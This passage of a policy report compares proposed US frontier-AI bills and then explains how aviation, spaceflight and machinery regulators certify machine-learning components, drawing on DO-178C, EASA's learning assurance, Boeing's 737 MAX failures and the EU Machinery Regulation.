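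The developer would choose its own verifier, as firms in Gujarat once chose their own pollution auditors. Under the bill's protections, the department would license only verifiers that had shown their independence from the industry. It would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Assigning verifiers to companies would be a stronger protection.

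The July text would also restrict the informal system. An emergency order would become the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could go to court over a hold imposed any other way. Officials might still privately request a delay for other reasons, such as a less immediate threat to national security.

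Trahan's revision keeps the private verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills. It also drops one of the July text's most contested provisions, which would have stopped states from setting their own rules for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

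#### The MONITOR Act

Of the three bills, only Schiff's would create a full licensing system. Independent organisations would test advanced models, but developers could not release them until the government approved them. In September, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

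Licensing, as in MONITOR, keeps a model off the market until an official is satisfied, so the developer bears the consequences of any delay. Under FRONTIER, a model goes on sale unless an official acts in time. Licensing is valuable when a mistake cannot be undone, as when a developer publishes a model's weights. But the agency would need enough staff to avoid holding up harmless models for months, and CAISI does not have enough. Licensing only the release would also fail to cover theft or internal use before release, a gap that Anderljung and colleagues pointed out.

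#### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE draft deals with internal use most directly. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company deployed it to customers or its own staff. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. If this had been law in the spring of 2026, evaluators might have had a chance to test OpenAI's research model before its agents started work.

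Embedded evaluators would also avoid some of the weaknesses of a laboratory test. They could examine a model during development, repeat a test after each important change, and ask its engineers how to get the most out of it. But like bank examiners, they could grow too close to the company. A laboratory elsewhere in CAISI could guard against that by repeating a sample of their tests.

A rule would need to define "deployed" carefully. Engineers constantly try out a model during training, so treating every trial as internal deployment would stop work. Covering only company-wide use could miss a small team running thousands of agents. A threshold based on what the model can do unsupervised, such as running code on the company's main systems, would probably work better than one based on how many employees use it.

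Beyond testing, the draft would allow CAISI to limit how fast a company's models' capabilities grow, or the resources that go into them, and to require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Maloy, the Republican sponsor, describes the bill more modestly. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), she says it gives companies clear rules, brings in outsiders to check their work, and leaves room for states such as Utah to set their own safeguards.

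#### How soon any of this could start

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills not passed by then lapse. The sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month delay the SAFE draft's biggest problem. Under the July FRONTIER text, the first verifier's report could take even longer. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, the department would have until 28 August to write the licensing rules. If it then licensed the first verifier at the end of November, the largest developers would have until the end of November 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until May 2029. The bill also sets no deadline for licensing a verifier. If no organisation qualified, the duty to hire one would never begin.

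Some delay is unavoidable, because an agency cannot write standards and recruit evaluators in a month. Congress could shorten the delay by replacing CAISI's voluntary agreements with a legal right of access that takes effect the day a bill passes, and letting the standards come later. CAISI already knows how to run the tests, so it could start with the few developers it works with now.

Some developers would prefer a lighter law. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill to members of Congress, and the draft leaked in October. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. A statute that spells out when officials may block a model can also remove the informal influence they have now. If the statute sets a very high bar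 for formal orders and closes every other route, developers could have more freedom to release a model than they do under the unpublished framework.

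## AI in aircraft, spacecraft and the plants that build them

An American developer can release an AI model without federal approval, but an aircraft manufacturer normally needs three approvals before it can deliver an aeroplane. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a type certificate once it finds that the design meets the airworthiness rules. It grants production approval once the manufacturer has shown that its factory and suppliers can build that design correctly every time. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. A company that wants to add equipment such as a new landing aid to an existing type applies for a supplemental type certificate. The European Union has a similar system, in which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves designs.

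Design approval and production approval guard against different mistakes. The software flaw that led to two fatal 737 MAX crashes was in the design, so all the first aircraft had it, however carefully workers had assembled them. The 737 MAX that lost a panel in flight in January 2024 had left the factory without four bolts that its design required.

### Tracing software from requirement to test

Authorities approve software as part of the aircraft. Manufacturers generally follow DO-178C, a standard that the American organisation RTCA published in 2011. They break down what the whole system must do into detailed requirements, write code for each one and test it. Their records link every requirement to its code and tests.

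Suppose a landing aid must warn the pilot when the aircraft drops too far below its glide path. An inspector can trace that requirement to the lines of code that compare the aircraft's height with the glide path, and then to tests just above and below the limit. The inspector can also start from a line of code and ask which requirement it serves. Code that serves no requirement needs an explanation, because it might do something nobody intended.

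The amount of work depends on the worst harm a failure could cause. DO-178C has 71 objectives for Level A software and 26 for Level D.

| Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit for an airliner, per flight hour | Software level | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 10^-9 | A | Every decision in the code, showing that each condition can change the result |
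| Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | 10^-7 | B | Every outcome of every decision |
| Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 10^-5 | C | Every statement |
| Minor | 10^-3 | D | No set amount |

The limits apply to complete systems, including the hardware. DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to software.

Conventional code can be traced to the requirements it serves, but a neural network's weights cannot. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, describes machine-learning functions as "inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements". If a network has to recognise a wet runway, nobody can point to the weights that do it, and an inspector who picks a single weight cannot tell which requirement it serves.

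Measuring how much of the code the tests run is also nearly useless for a neural network. The program that runs the network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so processing a single photograph can use almost every line. Tests can therefore cover nearly all the code and show almost nothing about whether the network can find a runway at dusk. The FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a page on its work in machine learning, states that safety assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

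### Three billion hours without a failure

A manufacturer might propose to skip the argument about weights and fly the system until everyone trusts it. If failures happen at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, testers need enough failure-free hours to bring that chance down to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

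For a limit of 10^-9 per hour, that comes to 3 billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would log 8.76 million hours a year, so it would need about 342 years. One failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. Any significant change to the software would mean starting again.

Simulators can accumulate test hours faster, but they only test the conditions their designers thought to include. For example, a simulated runway without glare on wet tarmac will not show that glare confuses the camera.

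Ordinary software faces the same problem, which is why regulators inspect the development process as well as the finished product. They cannot prove that a careful process leads to a failure rate of 10^-9, but they trust it partly because coding errors have caused very few airliner accidents over decades. Machine learning has no comparable record in aviation, and the traditional process does not fit it, so regulators need a new process before they can build up that record.

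Reliability is easier to demonstrate for small aircraft. For the simplest single-engine piston aeroplanes, FAA guidance has allowed a hazardous failure rate of 10^-5 per hour, which would take 300,000 failure-free hours to demonstrate. If 300 private owners each flew 200 hours a year, they would accumulate those hours in five years. A landing aid for light aircraft is therefore a sensible place to start, although someone still has to decide that it is safe enough for those owners to use.

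### How EASA would check a camera that finds the runway

In a concept paper published in March 2024, EASA used a camera-based landing aid built by the Swiss company Daedalean as a worked example. A camera on the nose of a light aircraft photographs the view ahead, and a neural network finds the four corners of the runway. Conventional software uses the corners to calculate the aircraft's position and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct glide path. The aid gives much the same guidance as a radio landing system but needs no transmitter on the ground. It works only in daylight and good visibility, on hard-surface runways.

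EASA calls its process learning assurance. For the landing aid, the main steps are as follows:

1. The company defines the conditions in which the network must work. These include altitude, distance from the runway, glide slope, sideways deviation, time of day and weather, as well as the brightness and contrast of the picture.
2. It collects pictures across all of those conditions and records where each one came from. People mark the runway corners in every picture, and others check their work.
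3. It divides the pictures into three sets, for training the network, tuning it and testing it. A separate group prepares the test set, which the developers cannot see.
4. It trains the network several times on different parts of the data, to check that the result does not depend on a handful of pictures.
5. It tests the trained network on runways it has never seen and in adverse conditions, and estimates how much worse the network will do in service than in testing.
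6. It converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer and tests it again, since compression or different chips can change the output.
7. It checks the complete system against the original requirements, and reviews whether the conditions and the data were adequate.

The third step is easy to get wrong. If the training and test sets contain different pictures of the same runway, the network can score well by memorising the hills behind it. Daedalean divided its pictures by runway and by landing to prevent this.

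These steps bring back some of the lost traceability. An inspector can name a condition, such as low sun three kilometres from the runway, and ask for the pictures that cover it and the test results, but still cannot trace a requirement to a weight. Covering every combination of conditions takes a lot of data. If the company divides each of its eight parameters into five ranges, there are 5^8, or 390,625, combinations, and thirty pictures of each would come to almost 12 million. Some combinations can't occur, but many of the rest will be rare, and the company has to justify any that it covers with few pictures or with artificial ones.

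Errors on single pictures also add up quickly. If the network processes ten pictures a second and gets one in a million badly wrong, it will make a bad error about once every 28 hours of use. Daedalean's software combines successive pictures, so one bad reading should not make the guidance wrong. But successive pictures are nearly identical, so whatever caused an error in one may well cause errors in the next fifty. The company therefore has to measure errors over whole landings as well as on single pictures.

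The display also shows an enlarged view of the runway with the detected corners marked, so the pilot can see if they are in the wrong place. The system stops giving guidance when a picture looks unlike its training data or its estimate of uncertainty is high.

EASA used the example to test the method and did not approve the product. The project had no full written set of requirements, which EASA says would be central to a real assessment, and the test flights used commercial chips not certified for aircraft.

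### How much the system may decide

EASA also classifies AI by how much authority it takes from the user.

| Level | Who decides and acts | Example from the concept paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The system provides information, and a person decides and acts | The camera landing aid |
| 1B | The system suggests a decision | A tool that picks out a radio frequency from a controller's speech and suggests it to the pilot |
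| 2A | The system acts under a person's direction, and the person can override it | Boeing's experimental taxiing system, which steers around obstacles |
| 2B | The system makes some decisions itself, under supervision | A virtual co-pilot that helps manage equipment failures |
| 3A | The system has full authority, and a person monitors it remotely | A future program that schedules corrosion inspections by itself |
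| 3B | The system decides and acts without supervision | None |

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) also describes a Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information but has no direct contact with the user or link to a decision.

The levels of authority are separate from DO-178C's levels of criticality. A system that only displays information can still cause a crash if the information is wrong and the pilot believes it. EASA therefore set a second limit in 2024. It would initially accept machine learning trained on labelled examples only where the software did not need to meet Level A or B. For systems trained on unlabelled data, it would accept only Level D.

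That limit matters for the landing aid, which EASA treats as able to contribute to hazardous failures. Such failures normally require Level B, so a system that could cause one by itself would fall outside what EASA was ready to accept. The company might avoid this problem by limiting what the aid does or by adding conventional equipment that independently catches its errors. Connecting the aid to an autopilot would make approval harder, because the system would have more authority and its worst failure could be more severe.

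### European rules still in draft

According to EASA's AI roadmap, the agency was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design with features the ordinary rules don't cover. Special conditions let a project go ahead, but the next company can learn little from them about what to expect.

EASA proposed general rules in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. The notice sets out detailed specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers Levels 1 and 2. A second proposal would then apply this framework to particular fields of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue the second proposal in 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments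 on the first proposal had closed in March, that EASA had yet to respond, and that the second proposal was still to come.

Meanwhile, EASA (2026) has extended its technical guidance in a third version of the concept paper, released in June for comment until 12 August. This version covers Level 3 and adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. Neither the concept paper nor the NPA is binding.

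Pilots have raised the most basic objection. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents them, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or track how they reach decisions. Taken literally, that would rule out the landing aid, since nobody can follow the calculation through all of its weights. This may not matter much in clear weather, because the pilot can see through the window whether the marked corners match the runway. In fog the pilot could not check this, and the objection would be much stronger.

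The EU's AI Act regulates AI that forms part of an aircraft mostly through aviation law, rather than by applying its main duties for high-risk systems directly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that when the Commission writes rules for AI that serves as a safety component, it must take into account the Act's requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements, with a framework it could later extend to other parts of aviation.

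An aircraft manufacturer will therefore deal with EASA about its landing aid and with the general AI authorities about a tool that ranks job applicants. This division is sensible because EASA already examines the camera, the display and the aircraft together. But "take into account" is a weak instruction, and its effect will depend on the final specifications. Until those are issued, the ordinary airworthiness rules apply to any AI on board.

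### The American route and the joint standard

The FAA released a roadmap for AI safety in 2024, according to AIN's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024). The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. A company can test a fixed landing aid and install the same version in every aircraft, but an aid that kept adjusting itself after each landing would soon differ from the version the FAA had approved. The roadmap favours starting with low-risk uses and relying on industry standards where possible.

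The FAA has not proposed a general rule comparable to EASA's. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft policies in late September 2026. A company with a machine-learning system has to work out the requirements with the agency through issue papers, which record how the FAA will handle an unusual feature of a design. This lets the FAA fit its requirements to the product, but other companies generally can't see the result, and two applicants with similar cameras could face different requirements.

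Congress is considering a bill that could help, the Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill has bipartisan support in both houses and is aimed mainly at electric air taxis and similar aircraft. The bill's text would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving issue papers and for deciding how far each project can rely on an industry standard. The FAA would keep sole discretion over that decision, so it would not have to accept a standard it considered inadequate.

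The most important candidate is a joint standard for machine learning, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls ED-324. The two organisations set up a committee in 2019 with members from industry, universities and aviation authorities. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from August 2025, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee does not appear to have announced publication since.

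Even after publication, applicants can rely on the standard only if the FAA or EASA accepts it as a way to show compliance, and the committee still has companion documents to write. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, which gives the committee's schedule as of mid-2025, lists reports on human factors and information security as due at the end of 2026, and an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning as due in June 2027. A US government research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), still described uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

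### What the FAA found in Boeing's factories

Production approval allows the FAA to keep inspecting after it has approved a design. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets. They had not recorded its removal, so nobody reading the factory's records would have known to check the bolts when the plug was reinstalled.

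The FAA then spent six weeks auditing 737 production. Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits, and the FAA alleged 97 breaches of quality requirements. Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselages, failed 7 of 13. At Spirit, FAA staff saw mechanics check a door seal with a hotel key card and use dish soap as a lubricant.

Each FAA audit of Boeing looked at one part of the process, and the FAA chose what to examine after an accident, so the 37% failure rate does not measure the share of aeroplanes that were unsafe. The more useful finding was how far daily work had drifted from written instructions. An auditor who read only documents would probably have missed a mechanic's use of a key card, which was unlikely to appear in any quality record.

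The FAA changed its own practice too. Michael Whitaker, then its administrator, told senators in June 2024 that the agency had been "too hands-off" and had relied too heavily on paperwork audits. It put more inspectors in the factories and limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month. Boeing produced a recovery plan and agreed to report regularly on measures such as the hours workers spent redoing jobs and the amount of unfinished work moving along the production line. In October 2025 the FAA raised the limit to 42 a month after its inspectors reviewed Boeing's progress.

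A production limit is a powerful tool because it costs the manufacturer money every month and the regulator can relax it gradually. It also gives managers a reason to improve quality, since they have to show improvement before they can build faster. It works best when the quality measures are hard to manipulate. Boeing, for example, could reduce its reported repair hours by finding fewer faults, so the FAA still needs people on the factory floor to check.

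### Letting the manufacturer approve its own work

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises manufacturers to approve some of the work themselves. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, around 1,500 Boeing employees were approving work this way, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff. These employees were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions.

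The 737 MAX had a new automatic function, MCAS, which could push the nose down. Faulty data from a single sensor activated it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Early in the 737 MAX project, the FAA let Boeing approve 28 of 87 certification plans. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing had meanwhile made the MCAS flight-control software much more powerful and more dangerous, allowing it to move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6 and to operate at lower speeds. Key FAA specialists did not understand the extent of the change.

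MCAS was ordinary software, and it largely met Boeing's requirements. An inspector who traced those requirements to code and tests might have found everything in order. The mistakes were in the requirements and in Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. Learning assurance has the same weakness. If Daedalean misjudged how pilots would react to a runway shown in the wrong place, perfect records of its images would not correct the error.

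Pressure on the employees who gave approvals made mistakes harder to catch. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that gave the FAA a say in who does this work and prohibited interference with them. Even so, the FAA alleged in September 2025 that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who held delegated authority to sign off an aircraft so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the colleague had found that the aircraft did not comply.

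Later that month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. FAA inspectors and Boeing's staff issue them in alternate weeks. This is a good way to restore delegation, because the FAA can compare its results with Boeing's. If Boeing's staff keep finding fewer faults than the FAA's inspectors on similar aircraft, the agency should find out why.

Delegating some approvals makes sense for an airliner with millions of parts, most of them familiar. Delegation is hardest to justify for a design feature that is both new and dangerous, as MCAS was. A neural network that guides an aircraft would be new to nearly everyone, so the FAA should keep those approvals itself until it has enough experience to judge which ones it can safely delegate.

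### AI that inspects parts or helps engineers

Most AI in aerospace factories and repair shops is not installed on aircraft, so it does not need approval as part of one. But if a camera system that looks for cracks misses one, a defective part can enter service. EASA gives the example of software that examines infrared images of an aircraft's structure, highlights possible damage and suggests how serious it is. A human inspector makes the decision and signs for it.

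EASA would largely treat AI inspection software like other test equipment. The aircraft manufacturer defines sample parts with artificial defects of known type and size. The repair firm trains the model for the structure, material and damage it will inspect, then shows that it classifies every sample correctly. A firm that wants to use AI in place of the manufacturer's specified method must show that the AI detects damage at least as well.

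The number of samples matters a great deal. If the software finds all of ten defects, it could still be missing up to 26% of similar defects, at 95% confidence. Engineers who test inspection methods have long used 29 as a benchmark. A method that found only 90% of defects would have less than a 5% chance of catching 29 in a row, since

0.9^29 ≈ 4.7%.

This holds only if the samples resemble real damage. Defects drilled neatly in a workshop may be easier to find than corrosion under old paint.

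Adding software can also make inspection worse. Suppose a human inspector alone finds 90% of defects. The software marks 90% of defects, but the inspector then looks only at the marked areas and wrongly dismisses one in ten of the real defects there. Together they catch 81%. EASA warns of such over-reliance. Regulators should therefore have firms test the inspector and the software together, perhaps by slipping parts with known defects into normal work. Firms also need to record which version of the software examined each part, so that they can find those parts if a version turns out to be faulty.

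European maintenance rules assume that a person signs for each task and releases the aircraft to service. EASA does not think the rules would need to change for software that only advises, but a Level 3 system that made the release decision itself would conflict with them.

Under EASA's proposal, an AI tool that helps an approved firm with other work may need no qualification of its own if people independently verify everything it produces. If the firm relies on the output without such a check in safety-related work, it should qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk. DO-178C already takes a similar approach to software tools.

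Under this test, engineers could use a general-purpose model to draft flight code if they put the code through the usual reviews and tests, but they could not let the model decide by itself which failed tests to ignore. Xcert AI, a product shown at EASA's conference in September, helps engineers work through certification requirements. If it overlooked a requirement and nobody noticed, the whole chain from that requirement to its test would be missing.

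Checking is weaker if the same model writes both the code and the tests. It might misread "at least 500 feet" as "more than 500 feet" in both, and the tests would pass. For the most critical software, DO-178C requires someone other than the author to do much of the verification. An inspector should probably not accept a second copy of the same model as an independent verifier. A tool that needs qualification also has to stay unchanged once qualified, which rules out an online assistant that its developer updates without notice.

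### Launch licences

Spaceflight regulation is narrower in scope than aircraft regulation. The FAA licenses commercial launches mainly to protect people and property on the ground, at sea and in the air, and does not certify that the rocket will complete its mission. Its rules limit expected public casualties to one per 10,000 launches. Congress has barred the agency until 2028 from issuing most rules to protect the people on board, although the agency can act after a death, a serious injury or a dangerous close call.

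A company has to show how likely its rocket is to fail at each stage of flight, where the debris would fall and how many people might be there. It also has to explain how it will stop a rocket that goes off course. The system that does this must usually be 99.9% reliable at 95% confidence. Proving that by testing alone would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, so here too the FAA relies on design analysis and component tests.

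Launch licence holders must admit federal observers and give the FAA a way to follow the countdown. In December 2020 SpaceX launched a Starship prototype from Texas although the FAA had not accepted its estimate of the danger from a possible explosion. The agency had SpaceX investigate and then required an FAA inspector to be on site for later tests. In March 2021 SpaceX postponed a flight because the inspector could not get there in time. Because an inspector's absence can delay a launch, the FAA has leverage but also an obligation to have enough inspectors.

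The FAA can also fine licence holders. SpaceX paid $175,000 after failing to submit data on possible collisions before a Starlink launch in August 2022. In September 2024 the agency proposed another $633,009 in fines over two launches from Florida in 2023. It alleged that for one launch SpaceX had used a new control room and skipped a required readiness check, and that for the other it had used a new propellant facility before getting approval.

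Withholding permission for the next flight has had a more direct effect. The first full Starship test, in April 2023, destroyed the rocket and damaged its launch pad, and the investigation produced 63 corrective actions. SpaceX had to carry out those that affected public safety and get its licence modified before it could launch again in November.

These powers cover AI only where it affects flight safety. FAA launch rules require companies to identify software that performs or affects a safety function, set requirements for it, test it and control changes to it. If SpaceX used a neural network to decide when to destroy a stray rocket, it would have to justify that network to the FAA. The agency would largely not review Grok itself, even if engineers used it to write the code.

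Neither the FAA nor the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordinarily reviews what AI models running on computers in orbit can do. The FAA reviews payloads for risks to public safety and national security, but it leaves communications satellites largely to the FCC, which assigns radio frequencies and requires plans to limit debris. The FAA could block a satellite's launch because its battery might explode, but an operator could send a new version of Grok by radio to a satellite already in orbit without another launch licence.

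## AI in factories, machinery and process plants

A robot arm lifts gearbox housings from a conveyor onto a workbench, behind a steel fence that keeps people away. To let workers reach the bench, the factory replaces the fence with a camera and a neural network that recognises people and stops the arm when someone comes near.

The safe distance from a robot arm depends on how quickly the camera recognises a person and how quickly the arm stops. Engineers usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. If recognition takes 0.3 seconds and stopping takes 0.4 seconds, the person covers 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 metres before the arm stops, so the system has to start reacting when the person is further away than that. A software update that slowed recognition by 0.1 seconds would let the person get 16 centimetres closer.

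### Safety integrity levels

Engineers use the term "functional safety" for protection that depends on a device, such as a camera, working at the right moment. A fence is different because it protects people just by being there. The main standard for functional safety, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent use | Chance of failing when needed, for functions in rare use |
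|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Workers approach the arm many times a day, so the hourly limits apply. Robot stop functions commonly have to reach SIL 2, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A fault is dangerous if it leaves the arm moving when it should stop, while an unnecessary stop only delays production.

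These limits apply to hardware that breaks at random, such as a relay. Design mistakes are in every copy of a product from the start, so IEC 61508 requires engineers to prevent them with set methods of specification, review and testing. A network that can't recognise a kneeling worker has a design mistake, but these methods work poorly on it because nobody wrote its behaviour as requirements, which is also the problem in aviation.

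Under the zero-failure rule used for aircraft, a manufacturer relying on testing alone to show that the system meets the SIL 2 limit would need about 3 / 10^-6 = 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years on one machine. A hundred identical robots could finish in under three and a half years if nobody changed the software.

However, an hour with nobody near the arm doesn't test the camera. If one person a day approaches the arm, the camera could miss about one approach in 42,000 and stay within the limit. In a busier factory with ten approaches an hour, the same camera would miss someone about once every six months, which is 240 times the limit. Test hours from one factory may therefore be poor evidence of how reliably the camera works in another.

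### What the ISO/IEC guidance recommends

International guidance relies on a structured argument instead of millions of test hours. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It also sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can check it. Existing safety standards are enough for some simple models. For others, engineers have to identify the properties the model needs and find methods to demonstrate each one. No known methods are good enough for the rest.

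The camera's network probably belongs in the middle group. Its manufacturer would need evidence that the network recognises people who are kneeling, carrying boxes or wearing dark clothes, and that it still works despite steam, glare and a dirty lens. The manufacturer would also need to show what happens when the network's confidence is low. This is easier for a robot arm than for an aircraft because stopping the arm is usually safe, although an arm that stops abruptly can drop what it is holding.

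The factory could also keep AI out of the safety function. A conventional laser scanner could stop the arm whenever anything came within two metres, while the camera slowed it earlier or planned its movements around people. The scanner can't tell a worker from a trolley, so it would stop the arm more often. Those extra stops are reasonable until manufacturers have better evidence about the networks.

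The 2024 document is a technical report, so it describes methods but contains no requirements that a product could pass or fail. The British standards body BSI says a follow-on series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will cover the same three uses and add details on machine learning and security threats. The part of the series with worked examples was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed comments in April 2026.

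### Selling the camera in Europe

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but a safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" has to go to a notified body, a private organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products. If a manufacturer builds such a system into a robot arm instead of buying it separately, the notified body assesses only that system.

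The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A camera that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies, but one whose network stays fixed after training may not. The fixed camera would still be a device that detects people, and its manufacturer could assess it without a notified body only by following harmonised standards (European standards that the Commission has officially referenced) that cover all the relevant requirements. No such standards exist yet for AI under the Regulation, according to Eurogip, a French body that works on occupational risks. A careful manufacturer will therefore probably use a notified body for either camera.

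It can choose among three procedures:

- **Type examination.** The notified body reads the technical file and tests a specimen. The manufacturer then builds the rest under its own control.
- **Full quality assurance.** The notified body audits the manufacturer's system for design, production and testing, including at its premises. It returns for periodic audits and can make unannounced visits.
- **Unit verification.** The notified body examines each machine individually, which suits a one-off installation.

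The technical file contains the risk assessment, drawings, test results and instructions. For a machine whose safety depends on sensor data, the file also describes, where appropriate, the system's limitations, its data, and how the company developed and tested the system. That is much less specific than EASA's steps for the camera landing aid. A good assessor could compensate by bringing new test cases, such as a worker crouching behind a pallet.

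The choice of procedure matters more for AI than for a steel guard, because the software can change after it is tested. In a type examination, the notified body may skip the parts of the file about keeping later units consistent with the specimen. It might test a camera in March and never see how the network had changed by December. Full quality assurance is better for a product that keeps learning, because the assessors can return and check how the company approves each change.

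The manufacturer also chooses and pays the notified body, much as factories in Gujarat chose their pollution auditors. To limit the conflict of interest, the European Union bans notified bodies from consulting on the products they assess and from tying their assessors' pay to the number or results of assessments. Notified bodies also have to tell one another about failed assessments, so a manufacturer can't easily hide a refusal and try elsewhere. But nobody assigns assessors at random or routinely repeats their tests.

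### After the camera is in use

Once the camera is on sale, a market surveillance authority can investigate if it has good reason to think the camera is dangerous. It can order a correction, withdraw the camera from sale or recall it. It can act even if the camera meets every requirement, which is useful when a neural network passes its tests and then fails unexpectedly.

The manufacturer has to keep the technical file for ten years and give the authority the source code if officials need it to check compliance. Companies in the supply chain must also be able to say who supplied them with a product and which companies they supplied it to. If a camera had a serious flaw, officials could trace it to the robot makers that bought it.

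Records are especially important after an accident. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI fails to brake for the driver's colleague. Neither the driver nor a safety representative has a record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

The Machinery Regulation requires self-evolving machines to be able to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year. It also requires a log of safety software versions that covers five years after each upload. These records exist only so that authorities can check compliance. The provisions give an injured worker no right to see them, and the one-year rule may not cover a network that stays fixed after training.

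### What changed in 2026

The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removed machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk rules, which would have applied to it from August 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by KAN, the German commission on workplace safety standards, describes this as a late amendment that remained contentious for a long time.

The Commission will instead write AI requirements into the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's rules on risk management, training data, records, human oversight, accuracy and security. They must also cover quality management, log storage, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

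| System | Main law | Applies from | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera that keeps learning and stops a robot arm | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027, with further AI requirements by 2 August 2028 | A notified body |
| AI safety component in a city's gas supply | AI Act | 2 December 2027 | The provider itself |
| AI safety component in a high-pressure vessel | AI Act and pressure equipment law | 2 August 2028 | Usually a notified body |
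| Software that only improves the arm's efficiency | Machinery Regulation, if it is part of the machine | 20 January 2027 | Usually the manufacturer |

The lighter treatment of the software in the last row does not apply if its failure could endanger someone. A program that speeds up the arm to save time may therefore count as a safety component, even if its maker does not call it one.

Manufacturers gain from the change because they generally won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani, who are trade union officials, object that it leaves workers in limbo for two years. They point out that companies may use AI Act standards in the meantime, but standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee. "Limbo" is too strong a word, since the Machinery Regulation already has some rules for learning systems. But the Omnibus appears to contain no fallback if the Commission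 misses its deadline, and Parliament or the governments can block the Commission's text.

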